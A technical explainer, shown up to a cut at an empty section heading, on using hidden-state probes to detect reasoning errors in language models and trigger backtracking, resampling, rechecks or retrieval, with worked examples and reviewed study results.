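# Probe-triggered backtracking and resampling of reasoning steps in language models

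## What does it mean to let a probe trigger a retry?

Probe-triggered retrying is a way to catch a language model's reasoning mistakes while the model is still writing. A small classifier, the probe, uses numbers the model computes internally to estimate how likely it is that the reasoning has gone wrong. If the estimate crosses a chosen threshold, the program running the model intervenes, for example by deleting the last stretch of text and having the model rewrite it, sampling more attempts, asking for a check, or fetching a document. The model's weights don't change. The appeal is that this can take less computation than the usual alternative, which is to solve every problem many times and take a vote, even on problems the model got right the first time.

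### How a model writes, and why an early mistake spreads

Language models write one token at a time, which is a word or part of one. To choose the next token, the model passes the text so far through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. In a model with seven billion parameters, this vector typically has 4,096 entries. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how it picks. At zero it always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks less likely tokens more often.

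In ordinary generation, a model cannot delete tokens it has already written. It may later write "wait, that is wrong", but the earlier tokens stay in the text and keep influencing what follows. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives an example. Once a model has written "Pluto is the smallest", it has few true ways to finish the sentence, and the GPT-4 of March 2023 finished it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. It could truthfully have written "of the nine planets that astronomers recognised between 1930 and 2006", but that is an awkward way to continue.

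Longer derivations are more likely to contain an error. If each step is right with probability p and errors are never corrected, a derivation of t steps is error-free with probability p^t. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange this formula to find the length at which a model still succeeds with probability s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). The chance of an error-free derivation falls to a half after 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and after about 34 steps at 98%.

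The formula treats errors as independent, but the same researchers found that they are not. They had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record held, the worse the models did on later turns, and larger models were no less susceptible. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, had already described models that back up an early false claim with more false claims. Asked separately, ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%, so missing knowledge doesn't fully explain them. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measures the effect from one factual claim to the next. After an unsupported claim, the next one was 1.28 times as likely to be unsupported in the smallest models tested and 2.85 times as likely in the largest. Part of this increase reflects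 topics the models knew nothing about, and the ratios fell to 1.08 and 1.71 among answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims.

Reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before they answer, are a partial exception. In the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues found that wrong answers in earlier turns did not affect Qwen3 models with thinking switched on. But a mistake within the current deliberation can still lead reasoning models to a wrong answer. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took correct conclusions to competition problems, changed the answer in them by 1 or 10, and used the result as the first step of a new attempt. One 7B reasoning model finished correctly 94.8% of the time from the unaltered step and 28.5% from the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%.

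Some planted mistakes don't affect the final answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted one step of a correct solution and forced the model to continue from there. With Gemma-2-9B, the corruption led to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of continuations on grade-school maths, compared with 22.3% on a test of general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. On the grade-school problems, the model mostly continued as if the bad step were not there. So a wrong step leads to a wrong answer mainly when the problem is hard for the model, and on easy problems an intervention may be unnecessary.

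### The probe

In its simplest form the probe is one line of arithmetic:

p(error) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, often the last token of a step. The vector w holds one weight for each entry of h, and b is a single number. The dot product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps w·h + b to a value between 0 and 1. The vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far the current state lies along it.

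Finding w and b requires labelled traces. Researchers run the model on problems with known answers, cut each trace into steps, mark each step right or wrong, and record its hidden state. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, −[y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)], where y is 1 for a wrong step and 0 for a right one. The loss is large when the probe gives a wrong step a low error score p or a right step a high one. Wrong steps are usually the minority, so most recipes give them more weight in the loss to keep the probe from labelling every step right.

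Grading the steps is the expensive part of building a probe. For *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) generated three solutions to each of 10,800 maths problems and had a language model grade every step with access to the reference answer. The grader was either the much larger DeepSeek-R1 or the model under study itself. Annotation cost $200, and training took four GPU-hours. Their probe is a transformer with fewer than 10 million parameters, which makes it more complex than the formula above but still far smaller than the models it reads. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with a two-layer network on the last layer's hidden state and found that in many cases a linear probe did just as well. Their probe outputs the probability that an answer is right, so the error score is one minus its output.

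### The loop, on one small problem

At run time every method in this family goes through some version of the same cycle:

1. Read the hidden state at the end of a step, or at every token, and compute the error score.
2. Compare the score with the threshold.
3. If the score is above it, act on the text.
4. Let the model continue writing.
5. Stop intervening once the number of retries reaches a limit.

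Take a baker who has 4 pounds of flour, buys 2 more, and uses 8 ounces per loaf. How many loaves can the baker make? Suppose the model writes:

- Step 1: 4 + 2 = 6 pounds.
- Step 2: 6 pounds is 6 × 12 = 72 ounces.
- Step 3: 72 ÷ 8 = 9 loaves.

A pound has 16 ounces, so step 2 should read 96 and the answer should be 12. Step 3 divides correctly, and its result is wrong only because it uses the incorrect value from step 2.

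Now suppose a probe scores each step, with the threshold at 0.6 (the scores here are invented). After step 1, w·h + b is −2.4, which the sigmoid turns into 0.08, so the model continues. After step 2, the sum is 1.5 and the score is 0.82, which triggers an alarm before the model writes step 3. The program can now respond in four ways.

The program can backtrack by deleting step 2, cutting the KV cache (the stored attention data for past tokens) back to the end of step 1, and letting the model write step 2 again. At temperature zero the same text produces the same continuation, so something has to change before the second attempt. The common remedy is to raise the temperature. *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) instead goes back a single token and adds a steering vector to the hidden state before the model picks again. Its trigger is a fixed rule rather than a trained probe.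 The rule fires when the hidden state sharply reverses direction from one token to the next while the model's next-token probabilities are spread across many tokens.

Resampling treats the flagged step as one candidate among several. For example, the program may draw four more versions of step 2 from the end of step 1 and keep the one with the lowest error score, or it may start whole new attempts at the problem and take a vote. Ni and colleagues score candidates at every step, whether or not one has been flagged, keeping five partial solutions and drawing five continuations of each. Resampling overlaps with backtracking, since a rewritten step is also a fresh sample, but backtracking discards the old version instead of keeping it as a candidate.

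In a recheck, the program keeps all the existing text and appends a line such as "Let me check that conversion" after step 2. The model continues from there with the wrong figure, 72, still in its context, which makes it more likely to repeat the error. Whether it corrects the error depends on the model.

Retrieval suits this error because the model got a fact wrong in the baker's problem. A search for the number of ounces in a pound puts the number 16 in the text, and the model redoes the conversion. If step 2 had instead read 6 × 16 = 86, the error would have been in the arithmetic, and no document would have helped. *SeaKR* (2024) makes the decision to search earlier. Before each reasoning step, it estimates the model's uncertainty from its internal states and searches only if the estimate is high.

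The retry limit matters because some problems are too hard for the model, and on those the probe score may never drop. *HeteroReason* (2026), which uses a reward score instead of a probe to trigger backtracking, allows five attempts per problem. After the last attempt, a program can keep the version with the lowest probe score or decline to answer.

Here, "backtracking" always means that a program deletes text and resumes from an earlier point. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* instead uses the word for revisions that a model writes on its own, which occur in 3–10% of the reasoning chunks it examines.

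### Counting what the probe gets right and wrong

An alarm on reasoning that was right is a false alarm. Wrong reasoning that raises no alarm is a miss. Suppose a probe scores 100 steps, of which 20 are wrong:

| | Wrong steps (20) | Right steps (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Score above threshold | 15 detected | 8 false alarms |
| Score below threshold | 5 misses | 72 left alone |

The detection rate is the share of wrong cases that raise an alarm, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of right cases that raise one, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Of the 23 alarms, 8 are false, so about a third of alarms are false even though the false-alarm rate is 10%. That share depends as much on the mix of right and wrong cases as on the probe. Gupta and Kumar's detector fires on 26.7% of the wrong cases and 22.0% of the right ones. They report that 78% of its alarms fall on problems the model gets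 wrong, but the model fails on about seven in ten of these problems overall.

Lowering the threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. AUROC summarizes a probe's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong case gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. But a retry system runs at one threshold, where two probes with the same AUROC can have different detection and false-alarm rates. The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, often 5%, is therefore more informative for judging a retry system.

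The meaning of "false positive" varies across the literature. Papers on verifiers, which are models that judge finished solutions, usually treat "correct" as the positive verdict, so a false positive is a wrong solution that the verifier accepts, or a missed error. Gupta and Kumar treat "error" as the positive verdict, so their false positive is a false alarm, in which correct reasoning is flagged as an error.

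These figures don't measure whether the final answers improve, so we also need to compare answers with and without the intervention. A case is rescued if its answer goes from wrong to right and broken if it goes from right to wrong. The gain is the number of rescued cases minus the number of broken ones. A false alarm on the baker's step 1 only takes a little extra time if the model writes 4 + 2 = 6 again, but it can break the case if the model writes 4 × 2 = 8 instead.

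### Where the idea came from

Two papers from 2023 supplied the two parts of the loop. Azaria and Mitchell developed the probe, a small network trained on a language model's hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. They assembled 6,084 simple statements on six topics and always tested the probe on a topic absent from its training. With the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% across topics for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Asking OPT directly whether a statement was true, with a few worked examples in the prompt, was barely more accurate than guessing.

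Results were weaker on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself, and they depended on the threshold. With the probe on the 28th of the 32 layers, accuracy was 64% when any score above 0.5 counted as true, and 71% with a threshold of about 0.88, tuned on held-out sentences. The researchers proposed, but did not test, having a model delete a statement flagged as false and generate another, with the old wording made less likely. They also noted a difficulty with longer texts, where the hidden state may carry traces of earlier true and false statements along with the latest one.

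Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, contributed a way to act on a detected error. They treated finding a mistake and fixing it as separate skills, which earlier work on self-correction had combined. To test error finding, they used 2,186 reasoning traces that Google's PaLM 2 produced on five tasks, such as sorting words. Each trace was marked with the location of its first logical error, if any. The best model they prompted, GPT-4, located the error (or correctly reported none) in 52.9% of cases, while human annotators without special training agreed with one another almost perfectly.

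Then they gave PaLM 2 the true location of the error. The program cut the trace just before the bad step, sampled up to eight new versions of that step at temperature 1 to find one that differed from the original, and let the model finish at temperature 0. As a control, they ran the same procedure from a randomly chosen step. Rescued cases are reported below as a share of traces whose original answer was wrong, and broken cases as a share of traces whose original answer was right.

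| Task | Rescued, true location | Broken, true location | Rescued, random location | Broken, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.1% | 11.8% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 6.7% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 11.4% | 21.6% | 13.3% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 0.0% | 10.6% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets (Dyck languages) | 18.1% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 15.9% |

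Knowing where the error is clearly helps, although on four of the five tasks retrying from a random place rescues about half as many cases. The figures in the broken column are less reliable, because most tasks had only 45 traces with right answers. Even with perfect error locations, some right answers became wrong, since a trace can contain a logical error and still reach the right answer. The net effect on accuracy depends on how accurate the model is to begin with. Using the rates for shuffled objects, Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model at 50% would rise to 68.6% and a model at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The section on false alarms covers the general form of this trade-off.

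The true location of a mistake is not known in practice, so they simulated imperfect locators and found that gains outweighed losses on most tasks once the locator was right about 60–70% of the time. The small classifier they trained reached 6% to 38% accuracy on tasks it had not seen. This was better than prompting the larger PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but well below the accuracy backtracking needed. The classifier was a language model that took the text of the trace as input, rather than a probe on hidden states. They noted that such a classifier could run at every step during generation. Replacing it with a probe like Azaria and Mitchell's would give the loop described above.

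Later sections cover newer results, but locating the step where reasoning goes wrong has remained difficult. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) finds that models struggle to locate the first wrong step in a student's solution, even when given the reference solution. In tests on reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) finds that hidden-state probes can indicate that an answer is wrong, but no single probe located the failing step more accurately than a rule based only on the length of the trace.

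## How well can a probe tell that a step is wrong, and which step?

A probe learns to predict whatever its training labels record. In this field the labels record one of three things: whether the trace ended in the right answer, whether a judge found a mistake in the step, or how often the model reaches the right answer when it continues from that step. The choice of label affects what an alarm from the probe means and how much text a program should delete after one.

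### Three kinds of label

The final answer gives the cheapest label. Researchers check the answer at the end of a trace and copy the verdict to every step in it. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, prove that with enough data a probe trained on such labels settles on

E[Y | h₁, …, hₜ]

where Y is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and h₁ to hₜ are the hidden states the probe has read up to step t. In words, the score is the chance of eventual success given the hidden states so far. The probe becomes a forecaster, although no label concerned step t itself.

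To produce a judged label, a person or a strong language model reads a step and decides whether it follows from the problem and the earlier steps. The label does not depend on later steps. Ni and colleagues trained ReProbe on labels of this kind.

For the third label, a program cuts the trace after step t, samples several continuations and records the share that end in the right answer. If 6 of 8 succeed, the label is 0.75. This measures the chance of success, which a probe learns only indirectly from final-answer labels. The method requires several extra completions per step, but *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes the resulting forecasts as more accurate.

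The baker's problem shows how the labels differ (the counts in the last column are invented):

| Step | Final answer | Judged step | Continuations that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 4 + 2 = 6 | wrong | right | 7 of 8 |
| 2: 6 × 12 = 72 | wrong | wrong | 2 of 8 |
| 3: 72 ÷ 8 = 9 | wrong | depends on the annotator | 1 of 8 |

Step 1 is a correct sum, but it is still labeled wrong because its label comes from the final answer. With many traces this does little harm, because similar first steps also appear in traces that reach the correct answer. Annotators can reasonably disagree about whether step 3 is wrong, since its error comes from step 2.

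On real data, labels from different methods often disagree. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) labelled 860,000 solutions both with sampled continuations and with a language model as judge. The two methods agreed on the location of the error in only about 40% of the data. The team then trained process reward models, separate language models that score each step from its text, and tested them on ProcessBench, a benchmark that asks for the first wrong step in a solution. The average F1 score, which combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, was 56.5 with human labels, 46.5 with the judge's labels and 40.1 with continuation labels, although the human-labelled set was less than a third the size of the other two. For picking the best of eight finished answers, continuation labels did slightly better than human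 ones (65.9% against 64.9%). Continuation labels, which record future success, seem better suited to choosing between answers than to finding mistakes.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) finds that continuation labels correlate poorly with human step labels whatever the sampling budget or the model. One reason is that the model may repair a bad step while continuing and still reach the right answer, as *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) illustrates. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that correctness so far and chance of success could be orthogonal, meaning that neither predicts the other. That seems too strong for cases like the baker's, where both fall at the same step, but a probe for one clearly can't replace a probe for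 the other.

### Which layer, and which token

A token's hidden state can draw only on the text up to that token, so most probes read at or near the end of a step. The best layer usually lies in the upper half of the model. Subhnil and colleagues tested layers of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have 36 layers each, and found that scores were similar across a broad range of layers and peaked at layer 23 in both models. They read layers 23 and 24 together, and adding a third layer made no measurable difference.

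Models may compute a forecast of this kind and use it internally. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) built conversations in which a model guesses a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each try. They took Qwen3-8B's average hidden state at layer 21 just after the text satisfied the rule and subtracted the average just before, which gave a direction. On 455 questions from AIME, a math competition for strong high-school students, hidden states moved sharply down this direction right before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed course. Pushing the hidden states down the direction made the model change course more often, and pushing them up made it do so less often.

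However, the direction mainly tracks confidence. It separates answers that the model, when asked, will label right from those it will label wrong. A confident wrong answer would score high, so a probe relying on this signal would miss the error.

### Mistakes in a single sum

Some of the clearest evidence of error detection at a single step comes from simple addition. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave three-digit sums such as 327 + 471 to Gemma 2 2B, a small model without long-reasoning training. Gemma splits numbers into digits, so they focused on the first digit of the result, where the model makes most of its errors. They read the hidden state at the equals sign, before the model writes any of the result. Using this state, probes predicted with about 92% accuracy which digit the model would write. Other probes recovered the correct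 digit with more than 90% accuracy, even though the model got half of these sums wrong.

Digits lie roughly on a circle in the space of hidden states. A probe that projects the state onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle therefore works well, while a linear probe that treats the digit as a quantity along a straight line fails.

These probes might have been doing the addition themselves. To check, the researchers looked at layer 5 of 26, where probes could already read the two input numbers almost perfectly. A probe that could add the inputs itself should have found the sum there too, but probes could recover it only from much deeper layers. The researchers cautiously suggest that the hidden state holds partial, noisy information about the correct result, which the probe cleans up.

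An error detector can compare the two digits and flag an error when they differ. Most versions, including a single small network trained directly on right and wrong results, exceeded 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Sun and colleagues then tested detectors trained on the bare sums on grade-school word problems that need only addition, with every step written as an equation. The detectors reached about 85% accuracy without retraining.

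In a final test on 685 of these steps, the detector raised 178 correct alarms and 22 false ones. The steps were roughly balanced between right and wrong, so it probably missed about as many errors as it caught. This may be partly because the test counted an error in any digit, while the detector was trained only on the first. After each alarm, the program added a line such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the sum. Of the five wordings tried, the best corrected 11.8% of the 178 errors, and four left all 22 of the wrongly flagged steps correct.

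The equals sign is a convenient place to probe because the probe can flag a mistake before the model writes it. Most steps in free-form reasoning have no such marker. The main experiments also cover only one model and one operation, though smaller checks with subtraction and with a second model, Phi-3, gave consistent results.

### Answers inside a long trace

Reasoning models often reach a candidate answer, reconsider it and try again, so a probe can score several answers in one trace. Zhang and colleagues split traces wherever the model started a new approach, marked by words such as "wait" or "alternatively", and merged the pieces until each contained an answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash compared each answer with the reference answer. The probe's input was the last-layer activation at the last token of each piece.

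For the reasoning model R1-Distill-Llama-8B, probe AUROC was 0.82 on the grade-school math set GSM8K, 0.84 on the competition set MATH and 0.67 on logic puzzles. AUROC was generally higher for larger models and exceeded 0.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME, though that test had only 104 answers from 25 problems.

The scores also work fairly well as probabilities. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers group answers by score, find the gap between each group's average score and the share of its answers that are right, and average those gaps. The error was 0.10 or less in 21 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, and 0.14 at worst. Good calibration makes it easier to choose a threshold, because an answer scored at 0.7 has about a 70% chance of being right. Probes can do much worse on datasets they weren't trained on. With the 8B model, a probe trained on MATH had a calibration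 error of 0.03 on MATH and 0.28 on AIME. A probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.80 on MATH but only 0.56 on the logic puzzles.

To see how early the signal appears, the researchers labelled each paragraph with the correctness of the next answer. The probe's accuracy peaked at 79% at the end of a piece. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way in, 10 points lower halfway and 5 points lower just before the end. But about 77% of this model's answers to the MATH training problems were right, so always predicting "right" would score about as well as the probe at its best. AUROC also improved towards the answer, which is better evidence of a real signal because a constant guess can't raise AUROC above 0.5.

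The same probe worked much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of the same family without long-reasoning training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal. That is plausible, but the probe also had fewer examples to learn from, because the instruct model gave only one answer per problem. The signal also exists in models without such training. Sun and colleagues found it in Gemma's arithmetic, and Subhnil and colleagues cite later work on hidden error awareness that decodes correctness from instruction-tuned models.

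A program can also use the probe's score to stop generation early instead of retrying. Ending each MATH trace at the first answer that scored at least 0.85 cut the 8B model's token count by 24% and lowered its accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%. Without early stopping, the model often kept checking answers that the probe had already rated as correct.

### Difficulty, length and wording

A probe can earn a high AUROC by telling hard problems from easy ones, without detecting anything that went wrong in the attempt. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, makes this precise by splitting the pairs of right and wrong traces that AUROC compares:

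AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between)

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both traces attempt the same problem. A score that depends only on the problem is the same for every attempt at it, so its AUROC within a problem is 0.5. But if an experiment samples one trace per problem, λ is zero, and one can't tell from the pooled AUROC whether the probe detects errors or hard problems.

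A probe's accuracy can largely reflect the difficulty of the problem rather than errors in the reasoning. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a probe predicts the outcome with an AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning, when the model has hardly had time to make a mistake. Bulut's close replica scored 0.849 across problems but 0.496, or chance, between attempts at the same problem. An estimate of difficulty made without using the trace reached 0.873 on 192,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1.

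Bulut also ran a preregistered test with two small models. A baseline using only question features and the model's identity had an AUROC of 0.83, and adding signals from the first 512 tokens raised it to 0.85. The test set had only 17 problems, and the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

Some evidence suggests that, later in the trace, hidden states carry a signal of correctness beyond question difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. It compares right and wrong attempts at the same question before either states its answer. On 73 such pairs, a hidden-state probe had an AUROC of 0.740 (interval 0.636 to 0.831), while token probabilities and question features together picked the right attempt only 52% of the time. But across questions,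 hidden states added only about 0.05 to a baseline that included the question features.

Length is another shortcut a probe can use. Wrong traces are often longer, since a model that hasn't found a solution tends to keep searching. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that trace length and puzzle type alone separated right from wrong traces with an AUROC of 0.86 on three kinds of puzzle.

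A probe that mostly measures problem difficulty can still be useful for resampling, because extra attempts are most likely to help on hard problems. It is much less useful for backtracking. If the score was already bad before the model wrote its first step, it gives no reason to delete any particular step, and a good rewrite may not improve the score.

### Failures that a retry could fix

Subhnil and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether probes can guide a retry. They sampled 144,000 traces from each of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, on 35,854 hard maths problems, and cut each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens. About 20% of the 4B traces and 17% of the 8B traces ended in a wrong answer. They reran these from the start of the problem and from roughly every second step, sampling 8 or 16 continuations at each point.

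They then asked, for each point, whether the chance of success there or at any later point in the trace still exceeded 10%. Including later points matters because eight continuations can all fail by bad luck. If continuations from a later step succeed, the trace was still recoverable. The answers sort wrong traces into three types:

- In a capability gap, the chance is already at or below 10% at the start. The model almost never solves the problem.
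- In a spoiled trace, the chance starts above 10% and falls to 10% or less at some step, and stays there. That is the unrecoverable step. An example is a sign error that the model builds on and never questions.
- In a near miss, the chance stays above 10% to the end of the reasoning, but this attempt still gives a wrong answer.

For the 4B model, about 56% of wrong traces were capability gaps, 39% were spoiled traces and 5% were near misses. For the 8B model, the shares were about 53%, 38% and 9%. Backtracking could do little for the capability gaps, so fewer than half of the wrong traces were recoverable.

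The main probe was a small transformer, trained on final-answer labels, that read the hidden states of every step so far. Its AUROC for the final answer was 0.81 at both model sizes, 4B and 8B. A classifier that used only eleven text features, such as how often the model checks its work and where the answer appears, reached 0.78 at 4B and 0.77 at 8B. The probe's advantage was statistically clear but smaller than the minimum of 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC by about 0.04, so the probe provided some information that the features did not. After the researchers controlled for length, difficulty and three other variables, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.73 at 4B and 0.72 at 8B.

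The misses fell unevenly. Here a miss is a wrong trace to which the probe gives at least a 50% chance of being right when the reasoning ends:

| Type of wrong trace | Missed at 4B | Missed at 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Spoiled trace | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 49.0% | 46.6% |

These rates are high partly because most traces were right, so a well-calibrated probe's estimate of success starts high and falls below 50% only with strong evidence. The gap between types is a bigger problem for backtracking. The 8B probe detected about half of the near misses, where the model could still have finished correctly, but fewer than a fifth of the spoiled traces, where backtracking is most needed. After controls for length, difficulty, answer position and the initial chance of success, spoiled traces were still 12.5 percentage points more likely to be missed than near misses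 at 8B, and 3.7 points more likely at 4B.

One explanation is that a model continues confidently once it has committed to a wrong path, while a near miss still shows signs of doubt. The experiment doesn't establish this, but it does show that the hidden states alone don't determine the pattern. A second probe read the same layers but was trained on continuation shares for the wrong traces. Given a spoiled trace and a near miss from the 8B model, the original probe rated the spoiled trace as more likely to be right 76% of the time, and the second probe only 40%. The second probe was slightly worse at predicting the final answer. The probes also differed in training schedule, step weighting, and whether they could use later steps when reading earlier ones, so the labels may not fully explain the difference.

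### Finding the step

For spoiled traces, the researchers also tested whether a probe could find the unrecoverable step, counting a prediction as a hit if it fell within two steps of that step. They compared the probe with a rule that uses only the trace's length. For a trace of L steps, the rule predicts step round(f · (L − 1)), with the fraction f fitted on other problems. If f is 0.75 and the trace has 21 steps, it predicts step 15. The rule does surprisingly well because unrecoverable steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through the trace at 4B and 75% at 8B.

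| Probe | Probe's hits | Length rule's hits |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to point to the step, 4B | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Same design, separate set of 818 traces, 4B | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| Trained on continuation shares, 4B | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Trained on final answers, 4B | 30.4% | 48.1% |
| Trained on continuation shares, 8B | 42.9% | 50.3% |

The probe trained on final answers did worst. It picks the step where its score drops most, which is a natural way for a retry program to choose where to cut. The pointing probe had access to the whole trace but didn't beat the length rule in any of ten training runs. The two picked different steps on about a third of traces, so the probe wasn't just reproducing the rule's choices. Averaging five pointing probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one training setup, but not reliably under another.

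A search that samples continuations did far better. It tested every second step, then narrowed the interval in which recovery became impossible, and came within two steps of the target in 80.4% of cases after checking 6.6 points per trace. That figure overstates the search's accuracy, because the search used the same stored continuations that defined the target. The search would also take a lot of compute, since four to eight continuations at each point add up to roughly 26 to 53 per trace, each up to 4,096 tokens long.

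Subhnil and colleagues give several reasons not to read this as proof that the information is absent. The target steps were estimated from only 4 to 16 continuations per point, and when the researchers relabelled 815 of the spoiled traces, 84 changed type. They think this noise is the main limit. A processing error also made the probes read too early, so for about half of the traces, the reading meant for the final step came from an earlier one. The team did not rerun the tests with corrected positions. All the results come from one model family on hard maths problems.

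A probe that runs while the model is writing may also fail to identify unrecoverable steps. Whether a step is unrecoverable depends partly on what happens later, and the hidden states at that step may not contain enough information to predict it.

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, report much better results, but on a different target, the first step that a judge would call wrong. They propose that correct reasoning moves through the space of hidden states in a regular way and that a first error makes it jump. They first built a "teacher" that measures each step against the correct steps of the same trace. This requires labels showing which steps are correct, so the teacher can't run on unlabelled text. They then trained a "student" network to imitate the teacher using only last-layer hidden states, averaged over the tokens of each step.

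On PRM800K, a set of maths solutions with human step labels, the student found the first wrong step in 92.9% of cases, compared with 68.8% for a linear probe. On ProcessBench it found only 34.4%, which was above the linear probe's 24.4% but below the 46.3% from tracking the model's uncertainty about each token. The student also transferred poorly to other models. When trained on one of Qwen, Llama and Mistral and tested on another, it found the first error in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with about 75% on the model it was trained on. When PRM800K was left out of training, accuracy on that dataset fell to 9.7%. Alvarez and Baheri conclude that the student learns quirks of particular models and datasets. They did not compare it with a rule based on trace length, so it is hard to tell how much of the 92.9% reflects where errors usually fall in PRM800K. The student also reads each trace in both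 directions, so it works only once the trace is complete.

### Where to go back to

The first invalid step and the unrecoverable step can be far apart. If the baker's model writes 72 ounces and later adds "wait, a pound has 16 ounces", step 2 was invalid but recoverable. A model can also make no false step but be unable to finish because it chose a hopeless method, such as checking thousands of cases by hand. A probe that detected invalid steps perfectly would therefore still miss some unrecoverable ones.

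Judging whether a step is valid also requires context beyond the step itself. Li and colleagues describe a logic puzzle in which the model assumes one case and, 24 steps later, contradicts that assumption. A process reward model missed the contradiction and instead flagged the later step where the model correctly withdrew the assumption. Experts agreed with only 9% of this reward model's flags for unsupported steps. An error can also become visible some time after it was made. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) presents a text-based method that traces a visible failure back to its source and locates the first error in 68% to 81% of flawed grade-school solutions. If an alarm comes at step 3 of the baker example, deleting only that step leaves the 72 in place, and the model will probably divide it by 8 again.

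For an invalid step, the program should resume just before the mistake, wherever the probe raised the alarm. This may waste work, since the model might have corrected the mistake on its own. For an unrecoverable step, the program has to resume before that step, but the point immediately before it is often a poor choice because, in most of the spoiled traces, the chance of success there was already 25% or less. Going back further discards more text but may give each attempt a better chance.

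A near miss may need only a new ending, because the model can still succeed from the last point tested. With a capability gap, there is no good place to resume, so a program would do better to stop or get outside help. Final-answer probes don't separate these cases well. The 8B probe missed capability gaps and spoiled traces at almost the same rate. A classifier that used a much wider set of internal features told them apart with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best baseline without internal features, but it could do so only after the trace had ended.

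## How does generation back up and continue after an alarm?

After an alarm, a backtracking program returns the model to an earlier point in the text and changes something to keep it from repeating the mistake. Returning to the earlier point is simple and exact. Published methods differ in how far back they go and what they change.

### Cutting the cache

Each layer of a transformer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which later tokens use to draw information from the earlier text. The KV cache stores these vectors so the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. Deleting the last entries therefore leaves the rest valid and returns the model to the exact state it was in before it wrote the deleted text.

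Suppose the baker's problem and step 1 take 60 tokens and the faulty step 2 takes 15. At the end of step 2, the cache holds 75 entries per layer. The program keeps the first 59 and runs token 60 through the model again to get the probabilities for the next token. It can skip this pass if it saved those probabilities earlier. The model then writes a new step 2 without reprocessing the problem.

Speculative decoding, a way to speed up generation, already relied on this operation. A cheap predictor drafts tokens, the main model checks them, and the program discards the ones that fail. In *Speculative Pipeline Decoding* (2026), for example, the program cuts the cache back to the last accepted token after each rejection.

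### Changing something before the retry

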